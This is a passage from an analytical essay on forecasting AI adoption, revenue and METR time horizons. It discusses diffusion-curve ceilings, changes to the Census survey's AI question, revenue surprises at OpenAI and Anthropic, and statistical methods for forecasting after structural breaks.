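Suppose the ceiling is 50% of firms, *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.5. When 10% of firms have adopted, the remaining 40% adopt at a rate of 0.12 a year, which adds 4.8 points a year. At 25% the gain is 6.8 points a year, and at 40% it falls to 4.2, because few potential adopters are left. If *p* is zero, the Bass curve is a logistic curve with *k* equal to *q*.

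### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Both curves need an estimate of *m*, and early data help as little here as they do with time horizons. For example, in the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Logistic curves with ceilings of 30% and 90% can both pass through those two points.

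| Date | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| November 2024 | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| September 2025 | 10% | 10% |
| September 2026 | 14% | 15% |
| September 2027 | 19% | 23% |
| September 2028 | 23% | 33% |
| September 2030 | 27% | 55% |

Halfway through the data, the two curves differ by a tenth of a point, while the survey's readings often move by half a point or more between rounds for no obvious reason. The gap is still only one point a year after the last reading, but by 2030 one forecast is twice the other.

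The two curves stay close because the one with the lower ceiling has a higher speed, 0.61 a year against 0.51. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, studied how this trade-off affects forecasts by fitting the Bass model to 12 innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, when cumulative adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% and the estimated coefficient of imitation fell by about 10%. If adoption went from 20% to 22% of firms, a ceiling estimated at 40% would typically become 42%.

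Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) found that Bass model estimates drift as later data are added, and by about the same amount in real adoption data as in data simulated from the model itself. The drift can therefore occur even when the model is correct. It comes from fitting three unknowns to a few noisy points that stop well below the ceiling. In situations typical of marketing, the fit can put the coefficient of imitation 30% too high and the ceiling 20% too low, so that a true ceiling of 50% is estimated as 40%. Adding parameters to make the model more realistic increased the drift in the six innovations where they tried it.

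A forecaster should therefore expect her estimate of the ceiling to rise, and shouldn't treat each rise as new information about AI. If she can predict that next quarter's estimate will be higher, she should raise the current one. How far she should raise it depends on the shape of the adoption curve. *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates* reports that the estimated ceiling instead falls as data arrive when adoption has a longer tail of latecomers than the Bass model allows.

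### Borrowing a ceiling from earlier products

When the data can't distinguish a ceiling of 30% from one of 90%, the forecast depends on the forecaster's prior. If she thinks the two ceilings are equally likely, her average forecast for 2030 is 41%. If she gives the higher ceiling an 80% chance, the same data lead to a forecast of 49%.

Such a prior can come from earlier products. Lenk and Rao (1990), in *New Models from Old*, put the Bass model inside a hierarchical model like those of the last section, with earlier products in place of the other benchmarks. Before a launch, the forecast for a new product is the average that the model expects across products. As sales come in, the forecast moves toward the product's own pattern. Lenk and Rao say that other methods either rely on a linear version of the model, which has many shortcomings, or forecast reasonably only after sales have passed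 their inflection point. A forecast is much less useful by then.

Analysts have since based forecasts on much more similar products. *A Bayesian model for prelaunch sales forecasting of recorded music* uses the sales of previous albums to forecast those of an unreleased one, and *Forecasting the penetration of a new product* uses black-and-white television to forecast colour television. These analogies are easy to accept because much the same people buy the new product for much the same purpose.

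The method suits AI less well. Bass modelled first purchases of durable goods, and a household that has bought a refrigerator stays an adopter. The Census Bureau asks whether a firm used AI in the last two weeks, so a firm can stop counting as an adopter. Most products with a full sales history also succeeded, so a prior built from them will tend to put the ceiling too high. The most serious difference is that a colour television in its fifth year did roughly what it did in its first, while AI models improve several times a year. The ceiling may be far lower for a tool that drafts emails than for one that completes a week's work unsupervised.

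In *An update on AI's most important number*, Epoch AI's You and Bye (2026) describe growth curves as stacked S-curves and ask whether each new level of capability starts its own diffusion curve. If it does, a ceiling that a forecaster treats as fixed will soon change.

### The Census question changed twice

The test set up in the table above never took place because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The wording went from whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 17.3% of firms said yes in the first round of the new question.

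A firm that used AI only for its accounts or marketing would have answered no in September and yes in November without changing anything it did. To a forecaster who joined the two series, adoption would appear to rise from 10% to 17.3% in two months, about 15 months' growth at the earlier pace.

She can check whether behaviour changed by measuring growth separately under each wording of the question and comparing the two rates. She can use the odds, the number of firms that use AI for each one that doesn't, because they grow at a constant rate on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The odds grew by about 65% a year under the old wording and at about the same rate under the new one, comparing its first three readings with the last three before October 2026. The match is partly luck, but it is what one would expect if the new wording raised the measured level of use without changing how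 fast AI spread. In a model, she would add an unknown shift at the date of the change, with a wide prior. The data can't separate that shift from a real jump in the same weeks. Separating them would require giving each version to some firms at the same time.

In the 11 months that followed, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, put it at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026, with firms expecting 22% within six months. The four readings for late June to early August were close to that forecast, between 21.5% and 22.4%. Firms had also been right a year earlier. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), around 9% of them planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and adoption was in line with that by the end of June. Later expectations fell behind actual use. The U.S. Census Bureau's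 *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI in six months, but the actual share passed 23% in August.

Growth had sped up in the meantime. The three-survey average of the share rose 2.3 percentage points in the 20 weeks to mid-April and 4.4 points in the next 22. On a logistic curve with a 30% ceiling, gains shrink once adoption passes 15%, and this series started above that, so its gains should have shrunk. No logistic curve with a fixed ceiling fits well, because proportional growth on such a curve can only fall, and here it rose from about 0.6% to 0.9% a week. This is only modest evidence that the ceiling is moving, because it rests on less than a year of noisy readings.

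An analyst could have made the opposite mistake a year earlier. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a September 2025 chart by Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, in which AI use among firms with at least 250 employees seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. A logistic curve fitted that month would have had a ceiling close to 14%. On the broader question, AI use in the same group rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

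The second change was to the name used for AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and from 19 October the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9% and "yes" from 24.6% to 24.2%. The Bureau hasn't explained the rise, and nobody has shown that the new name caused it.

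Adoption stalled on the headline figure but rose from 27.2% to 28.1% among firms that answered yes or no. In the next round, the headline figure was 25.0%. A forecaster shouldn't change her trend because of a 0.4-point dip that coincides with a new wording, but she should widen her error bars, because either way of counting may be wrong.

Other surveys differ by far more than any of these changes. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports 86% among graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses, who are not a typical group. The Census figure of 18% rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. A forecast that "AI adoption will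 reach 50%" is unclear unless the forecaster names the survey, the question and the weighting.

### Revenue beat nearly every forecast

Unlike adoption, revenue isn't capped at 100%, but it must stay well below the size of the economy. You and Bye put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. They calculate that if it tripled every year, it would match the world economy in about six years, which they don't regard as a reasonable forecast. Growth has to slow, but it isn't clear when.

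On one possible path for a maturing industry, annual revenue growth slows from threefold to twofold, then to 50% and then to 20–30%. Starting from $105 billion, revenue would reach about $1.2 trillion after four years on this path, compared with $8.5 trillion if it tripled every year. Revenue triples in the first year on both paths, so next year's revenue can't distinguish them.

Forecasters mostly expected the slowdown too early. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic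 was actually earning about $65 billion.

Anthropic's own plans were also too low. Epoch AI had fitted an exponential to the company's revenue and found tenfold growth a year, with weak signs of a slowdown to sevenfold after July 2025. Investors had heard that the company projected fourfold growth or less in 2026. Starting from $9 billion at the beginning of the year, tenfold growth would bring revenue to $90 billion by the end of the year, sevenfold growth to $63 billion, and fourfold growth to $36 billion.

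| Growth a year | Implied annualised revenue, end of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| 4 times (company projection, at most) | $20 billion |
| 7 times (trend after July 2025) | $28 billion |
| 10 times (whole trend) | $34 billion |
| Reported | $65 billion |

A standard model-selection test had moderately favored the version with a slowdown, by a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1. Growth may have slowed in the second half of 2025, but that version's slope poorly predicted the following seven months.

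Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year but grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in early 2026. Revenue roughly tripled in the first quarter, and tripling for four quarters in a row would multiply it by 81. Annualising a single quarter also raises any measurement error or one-off gain to the fourth power.

A few months later, the yearly figure overstated current growth. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. But *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 145% to 45%, and 45% a quarter is about 4.4-fold a year. The yearly figure still included the burst of growth in early 2026, so a forecaster who looked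 only at that figure would have missed the slowdown. Investors who had talked of a $2 trillion valuation in mid-August lowered that to around $1.3 trillion.

In the spring, Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year after overtaking OpenAI or slow to OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Third-quarter growth looks like the slower rate. But growth over the second and third quarters together is still more than tenfold a year, so it would take at least one more ordinary quarter to confirm the slowdown.

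Some forecasts were too low, but Todd now thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high. Revenue would grow from $30 billion to $225 billion in a year at the 7.5-fold annual pace of the year to August, so his forecast requires that pace to last until December.

### A surprise in one measure is a partial surprise in the others

Forecasters often use "adoption" for several quantities at once. Revenue from a product is the product of three of them:

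$$\text{revenue} = \text{users} \times \text{use per user} \times \text{price per unit of use}$$

Revenue is the number of users multiplied by use per user and by price. The number of users has a hard ceiling, while use per user has a much higher one, especially when software agents can work unattended. Price usually falls. The logarithms of the three factors add up to the logarithm of revenue, so a forecaster can see which factor produced a surprise.

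Between early January and early August 2026, the share of US firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau, rose from 18.2% to 22.4%, a factor of 1.23, while the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5-fold. If all that revenue had come from American firms, the increase in firms using AI would explain only about a sixth of the growth in logarithmic terms. The rest would come from firms using more AI or paying more for it. In practice, some of the growth also came from consumers and foreign customers.

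*The demand for frontier intelligence*, from OpenAI, reports that weekly requests per active business user rose 1.4-fold between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while requests to OpenAI's large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold. Businesses were mainly moving to more capable models, and a count of users or of all requests would have missed most of that shift.

A company can even miss its target for users while beating its target for revenue. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users later than OpenAI had planned. But OpenAI had budgeted for revenue to grow about 2.2-fold in 2026, which would have put revenue near $33 billion by August, and it had passed $40 billion by then. A forecaster who cut her revenue forecast because of the user count would have made it less accurate.

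Use of generative AI at work also surprised experts, by a smaller margin. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was that generative AI would assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, and Todd reports an actual figure of 5.7%. He calls these shares of work tasks, but the panel's question is about hours, as quoted in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* The share had been about 4.1% in November 2024, so the panel expected almost no change over a year in which it grew by nearly 40%. Two more years at that pace would give 10% or 11% in 2027, between the panel's 8% and Todd's 12%.

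If the forecaster's uncertainties about two measures *A* and *B* are roughly normal, then a surprise in *A* should move her forecast of *B* by

$$\Delta_B = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}\,\Delta_A$$

where $\Delta_A$ is the size of the surprise, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are her standard deviations for the two measures, and ρ is the correlation between her errors on them. Suppose that she is uncertain about revenue by 0.8 doublings and about the share of firms by 0.2 doublings, and that the correlation is 0.3. Revenue then comes in a full doubling too high. Her forecast for firms should rise by 0.075 doublings, for example from 25% to 26.3%.

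The correlation between surprises in capability and surprises in usage is hard to estimate, and there is little evidence on it. OpenAI compared 19 kinds of department within businesses and found a correlation of 0.34 between how much its newer model had improved on a department's tasks and how much that department's use of frontier models grew. If that correlation held elsewhere, a capability surprise of one standard deviation would justify moving a usage forecast by about a third of a standard deviation. But the estimate comes from one pair of models at one company, and it is based on differences between departments rather than forecast errors over time.

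### What a slowdown in revenue can mean

Revenue measures what companies sold, which may be less than customers wanted to buy. When chips are scarce, revenue follows supply, so a slowdown doesn't show how close demand is to its ceiling. The other measures help distinguish a supply shortage from slowing demand.

| Cause | Use across the industry | Price of AI models | Cost of renting chips |
|---|---|---|---|
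| Demand nears its ceiling | Flattens | Falls | Falls |
| Too few chips | Flattens | Holds or rises | Rises |
| Price war | Keeps growing | Falls | Holds or rises |
| Customers move to a rival | Keeps growing | Little change | Little change |

In spring 2026, the evidence suggested that chips were scarce. Rental prices had usually fallen by around 30% a year, but Todd reported that they had risen 30% in four months, and he thought Anthropic's growth could not last because there wasn't enough computing capacity. Anthropic probably couldn't serve all of its demand then, so part of its later growth may have come from meeting demand that already existed. More capacity is on its way. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027,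 nearly all for computing, which is about equal to its annualized third-quarter revenue.

By autumn the signs looked more like competition on price. Hürriyet Daily News cites an estimate by Morningstar, a research firm, that the price of the same amount and quality of AI work had fallen 97% since the end of 2024. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests between models, open models' share of the text processed rose from 13% in April to more than half in August, though Anthropic still collected nearly two thirds of the spending. A forecaster could therefore conclude that Anthropic was losing or winning the market, depending on whether they tracked volume or revenue.

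Falling prices also make revenue a poor measure of use. Combined revenue grew about 16-fold from the start of 2025 to August 2026. If customers had kept buying the same quality as its price fell, use would have had to grow about 550-fold to produce that increase. Use actually grew by less, because many customers moved to newer, more expensive models. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. Revenue alone isn't enough to determine how much use grew.

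The mix of companies also distorts the total. Anthropic's rising share has pulled combined growth toward its own faster rate, as described earlier. You and Bye add that the two companies record revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, OpenAI records only the part it receives, while Anthropic records the full price. Suppose a customer spends $100 on OpenAI's models through a cloud provider and OpenAI receives $30. If the customer switches to Anthropic, combined recorded revenue rises by $70, though nobody is using or paying for more AI.

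Some of the revenue isn't adoption in the usual sense. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, probably including AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* (2026) reports that the number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900. That increase includes both new customers and existing ones whose spending grew to that level.

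The cause of the change of pace within 2026 is therefore uncertain. You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a threshold of usefulness around the release of Opus 4.5, much as ChatGPT did in 2022, and that growth may now settle at a slower rate, as OpenAI's did in 2024 when it fell from more than tenfold to threefold. The third-quarter results fit that account, but they also fit a price war in which use is still growing quickly. Until rental prices and usage figures for the same months are public, forecasters have good reason to lower their forecasts of Anthropic's revenue after that quarter, but much less reason to lower their forecasts of how many firms will use AI.

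## How much of the old data to keep after a break

When a forecaster concludes that growth has changed pace, she has only a few data points at the new pace. Older data would make her estimate less noisy, but they describe a trend that has ended. The three doubling times that METR published in January 2026 differ mainly in how far back the data go, and the choice among them changes a one-year forecast almost fivefold. Starting from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, one more year of growth gives about 43 hours at the 196.5-day doubling time for the whole series, 83 hours at the 130.8-day doubling time for models since 2023, and 209 hours at the 88.6-day doubling time for models since 2024.

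### Bias against noise

A simple average shows the trade-off. Suppose the forecaster has $v_1$ readings of yearly growth from before the break and $v_2$ from after it, each with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Growth rose by $\delta$ at the break. If she averages all the readings, the old ones drag her estimate down by $\delta$ times their share of the total, but the noise averages out over more readings. Her expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance that remains:

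$$\delta^2\left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{v_1+v_2}$$

If she uses only the new readings, the bias disappears and the error is $\sigma^2/v_2$. Comparing the two expressions shows that the old readings reduce the total error whenever

$$\delta^2<\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{v_1}+\frac{1}{v_2}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the old and new averages. Using all the old data therefore helps only if the true change is smaller than the standard error of her estimate of it, and she would struggle to detect a change that small.

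The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in doublings a year, assuming 12 old readings, four new ones and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings a year.

| Rise in growth at the break | Four new readings | Four new and four old | All 16 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
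| 2 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 1.51 |

Discarding the old data doubles the error if nothing has changed, but keeping all of it multiplies the error by six if growth has risen by 2 doublings.

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) proves a more general version for regression models. A forecaster should include more old data if the break is small, if there are few new readings, or if the noise grew at the break, because the old readings are then more precise. METR's series meets the last condition. The 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet spans a factor of 3.3, while Ajeya Cotra gives one for Opus 4.6 that spans a factor of 12. The proof also assumes no further break before the forecast date.

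### A slope needs more readings than an average

Shortening the window adds more error to a fitted trend line than to a simple average. With a reading every three months and noise of half a doubling, a line through eight readings gives the growth rate with a standard error of 0.31 doublings a year, and a line through four gives it with 0.89. Halving the window nearly triples the error of the line but raises the error of a simple average by only 41%. If true growth were 4 doublings a year, four readings would leave her with a 95% interval from about fivefold to 54-fold annual growth. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest a window at least two or three times as long as the number of unknowns. A line has two unknowns, so she needs at least four to six readings.

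Old data can still help estimate the level of the new trend when they no longer help estimate its slope. If the forecaster makes the new line start where the old one ended, only the slope is unknown, and she can estimate it from four readings with a standard error of 0.37 doublings a year. But if the series also jumped at the break, this constraint makes her count the jump as growth. A jump of one doubling would add 1.3 doublings a year to her estimate of the slope.

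She can also keep everything and weight it unequally. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, give each stretch between breaks its own weight. For the simple average, the best weight on the old readings' mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2/v_2}{\delta^2+\sigma^2/v_1+\sigma^2/v_2}$$

With the numbers in the table and a rise of 0.5, this is 19%, and the typical error falls from 0.25 to 0.23. The gain is small, and she has to know $\delta$ to get it. If she instead uses the size of break she expected beforehand, the formula becomes the partial pooling of the hierarchical model, with the old growth rate as the group average. How much old data she keeps then reflects how large she thinks breaks are.

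### Letting old readings fade

A forecaster who can't date the break can discount old readings gradually. Robert Brown and Charles Holt developed this method, exponential smoothing, in the 1950s. Each new reading moves the estimate a fixed share *w* of the way toward that reading, so the weight on any older reading is multiplied by $1-w$ every time another arrives. If *w* is 20% and the readings jump from 2 doublings a year to 4, the estimate is 2.4 after one new reading, 3.2 after four and 3.7 after eight. The forecaster doesn't have to decide whether a break happened, but the forecast takes several readings to catch up when one does.

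The best value of *w* depends on how much the true rate moves. Suppose it takes a random step between readings, and let *q* be the ratio of the variance of those steps to the variance of the noise. In 1960 John Muth showed that exponential smoothing is the best forecast for such a series. To find *w*, measure all variances in units of the noise variance. Just before a reading, her uncertainty about the rate is *p*, and Bayes' rule gives the reading a weight of $w=p/(p+1)$. The reading cuts her uncertainty to *w*, and the next random step adds *q*, so once the process has settled, $p=w+q$. Substituting this gives $w^2+qw-q=0$, and therefore

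$$w=\frac{-q+\sqrt{q^2+4q}}{2}$$

When *q* is 0.01, the steps in the underlying rate are a tenth as large as the noise, and a new reading gets a weight of about 0.10. When *q* is 1, the steps are as large as the noise and the weight is 0.62. The weight is the same however surprising the reading is, so a low *q* makes the model slow to adjust after a sudden break, and a high *q* makes it overreact to noise when the rate is stable. A dozen readings are also too few to estimate *q* reliably. The best-fitting value is often zero even when the rate does drift, and the model then averages all the data.

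A drifting growth rate makes long forecasts very wide. If the rate drifts by 0.5 doublings a year, the drift alone gives a five-year forecast a standard deviation of 3.2 doublings, or about a factor of nine in either direction.

### Starting again from the latest reading

A forecast needs a starting level as well as a growth rate. *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (Clements and Hendry, 1999) traces most failures of economic forecasts to shifts in the level of a series. One remedy is to start from the latest observation, $y_T$, instead of the fitted line's value for that date. The forecast for *h* years ahead is then $y_T+\hat g h$, where $\hat g$ is the estimated growth rate.

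After a one-time jump of size *J*, a forecast from the old line is too low by *J* at every later date. Restarting from the latest reading removes that error but adds that reading's noise to the forecast. If the forecaster knows the growth rate, the expected squared error is $J^2+\sigma^2$ from the old line and $2\sigma^2$ from the latest reading, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each reading. Restarting is therefore more accurate when *J* is larger than $\sigma$.

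Restarting the forecast from today's level only partly helps when the growth rate has changed. Suppose that nine months ago growth rose from 2 doublings a year to 4. The old trend line is now 1.5 doublings too low, and if the new rate continues, it will be 3.5 too low a year from now. A restarted forecast that keeps the old growth rate will be 2 too low by then.

The method does worst when the latest reading is an outlier. *Robust approaches to forecasting* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2015) derives how a family of such methods behaves when that reading contains a measurement error or a one-off shock. One compromise is to shift the old line by its average gap from the last four readings. This cuts the extra noise variance to a quarter, but the forecast lags if growth is speeding up.

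The forecasts of 43, 83 and 209 hours all restart from Opus 4.6, so an error in its 12-hour horizon affects all three equally. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results without treating the human completion times as exactly known. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though it could change more if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be checked from the public data. These results support Kwa and colleagues' preference for the slope over any single horizon. A forecaster who restarts from one horizon is relying on the less reliable measure, and averaging over several models wouldn't remove a systematic error.

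### Widening the uncertainty once

*Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models* (Mike West and Jeff Harrison, 1989) describes how a forecaster can intervene in a model when she has reason to think conditions have changed. She keeps her estimate of the growth rate but increases her uncertainty about it.

Suppose a forecaster estimates growth at 2 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.5. A reading of 4 gets a weight of 14% and raises her estimate to 2.3. If she first widens her standard deviation to 1, the same reading gets a weight of 80% and raises her estimate to 3.6. The weights on the next three readings then fall to 44%, 31% and 24% as she becomes more certain of the new rate. A drifting-rate model with *q* at 1 would keep giving each new reading a weight of 62%.

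The table compares four of these methods with an equal-weight average. All five start from the same 12 old readings, which average 2, and use the same noise level of 0.5. The last column gives the typical error after four more readings if growth never changed.

| Method | After one reading of 4 | After four readings of 4 | After readings of 4, 2, 2 and 2 | Typical error if growth is still 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
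| Equal weight on all readings | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.13 |
| New readings only | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Exponential smoothing, *w* = 0.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.17 |
| Drifting rate, *q* = 1 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.33 |
| One-time widening | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.24 |

Widening once works almost as well as knowing the date of the break, but with either method a single fluke still distorts the estimate four readings later. The drifting-rate model recovers from a fluke fastest but makes the largest errors when nothing unusual is happening. She should therefore widen only when evidence from outside the series, such as a new way of training models, suggests a change. If she widens after every surprise, every outlier will get a weight of 80%.

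### Averaging over break dates

If she isn't sure when the break happened, or whether it did, she can make a forecast for each possible date and average them. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, write the average as

$$\hat y=\sum_k \alpha_k m_k,\qquad \alpha_k\propto\pi_k\,p(\text{data}\mid k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the forecast that uses only the readings after date *k*. Its weight $\alpha_k$ is proportional to the prior probability $\pi_k$ of a break at *k* times the likelihood of the data if the break came then. After a large break, nearly all the weight soon falls on the right date, so the method in effect uses only post-break data. After a small break, the weight stays spread across dates, so old data keep some influence.

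Dudley and colleagues simulated series of 30 readings with a break after the twelfth. A forecasting model told only that the break would fall between the tenth and the twentieth reading recovered more slowly than one told the date. It also did worse before the break, because its forecasts allowed for a change that hadn't happened yet.

In another of their experiments, the new process was roughly the old one with its sign reversed. The best forecaster still used the old readings, because the relation between the two processes was known. If breaks in AI progress usually doubled the growth rate, a well-measured old rate of 2 doublings a year would be evidence for a new rate of 4. But forecasters have seen too few breaks in AI progress to rely on such a rule.

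Pesaran and Timmermann compared the main options on simulated series of 100 and 200 readings, with 5,000 series for each set-up. Averaging forecasts from windows of many lengths worked best after small breaks, but it did badly when every window included readings from before the break. After large breaks, estimating the date of the break first worked better. Their formula for the ideal number of old readings did slightly worse than using only the readings after the break, because it requires the date and size of the break and the data gave poor estimates of both. When a large break came after the 75th of 100 readings, the estimated date was the 62nd reading on average.

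### Combining METR's three doubling times

METR's three doubling times can serve as the candidates in such an average. If a forecaster weights them equally, starts from a horizon of 12 hours and allows for noise of half a doubling in next year's reading, her median forecast is 85 hours, with an 80% interval of 36 to 250 hours. She gives a 25% chance that the horizon will exceed 167 hours, a month of full-time work, and nearly all of that probability comes from the fastest trend. A single bell curve with the same noise, centred on the average of the three growth rates, would put the chance at 4%.

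If she has to publish one number, she could take the midpoint of the slowest and fastest forecasts in several ways. Averaging the hours gives 126. Averaging the growth rates, which is the same as taking the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives 95 hours. Averaging the doubling times gives 143 days, and so a forecast of 71 hours. The average in hours is closer to the fast trend because 209 is much larger than the slow forecast, while averaging doubling times favours the slow trend because a doubling time is the inverse of a growth rate. Averaging growth rates is the most natural choice for a series that forecasters plot on a logarithmic axis, but she should name the scale whichever she uses.

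The equal weights are arbitrary, and the three trends are not independent, since all of them include the models from 2024 onwards. The choice of task suite adds uncertainty too. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's old suite and 89 on the new one, and using the old figure would lower the fastest forecast from 209 hours to 123. METR re-scored only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, so the trend since 2019 still uses old-suite figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

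The newest data don't necessarily give the best estimate either. A trend that starts in 2024 may overstate how fast horizons of several hours will grow, because GPT-4o's horizon of five or six minutes lies in Fithian's flat range of difficulty.

Fitting a trend to a very short window can give implausible results. According to akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal*, adding Opus 4.6 in February shortened METR's doubling time to 183 days for the whole series and 123 days for the data since 2023. The newsletter's own fit to the last six months gave 45.5 days. At that rate, a 12-hour time horizon would grow in a year to more than 3,100 hours, or about 19 months of full-time work.

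### Technology costs and the pandemic

Other fields offer more history to test these methods on. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), combined a short window with a restart on cost data for 53 technologies. In their model, a technology's cost (in logarithms) changes each year by a steady rate plus a random shock, and the shocks never fade. A forecast therefore starts from the latest cost and extends the average change over the last *m* years. If the shocks have variance $\sigma^2$ and are independent, the error variance $\tau$ years ahead is

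$$\sigma^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated rate. Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from many past dates, each using five years of changes. Once they allowed for shocks that carry over partly into the next year, the errors for all the technologies fitted roughly the same distribution. If yearly shocks to AI horizons had a standard deviation of half a doubling, the formula would give a five-year forecast a standard deviation of 1.6 doublings, or a factor of three in either direction. In this model a series has no tendency to return to its old line, so a technology that gets ahead of its trend is likely to stay ahead.

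Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri, in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), studied how to handle a long, stable set of data that ends with a few extreme months. A vector autoregression forecasts several economic series from their recent values, and the first months of the pandemic were far outside anything in the earlier data. Their method keeps those months but allows the noise to be much larger from March 2020 and then fade. They found that dropping the pandemic months may be acceptable for estimating how the series are related, but is wrong for forecasting because the forecasts then vastly understate the uncertainty. A forecaster of AI progress can likewise estimate the growth rate from a long window and the size of the errors from recent years.

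### The case for a return to the old pace

In 2025 and early 2026, many forecasters thought the recent fast growth in time horizons would not last. They argued that reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, had given progress a one-off boost that would soon run out. Companies had begun to train models heavily with RL, which started with a small share of their computing. If RL takes 1% of a training budget, a company can increase it tenfold and still use only 10%. Once RL takes half, the company can at most double it, and after that it grows only as fast as the budget.

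In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published by Redwood Research in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt forecast that METR's horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years. It had doubled about every 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, so his forecast was about halfway between the 2025 and longer-run rates. He thought the data fitted a one-time bump when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, followed by something closer to the historical rate. GPT-5 apparently wasn't built on a much better pretrained model, which suggested to him that returns from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text, had become weak. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

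In early 2026, after METR's faster estimates had come out, *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable fraction of computing. Returning to the old growth rate would not bring horizons back to the old trend line. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, they would be about ten times longer than on the old trend, which is equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate. Greenblatt expected a two-week horizon, or 80 working hours, around the start of 2028. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, his 170-day doubling time would give that horizon in May 2027.

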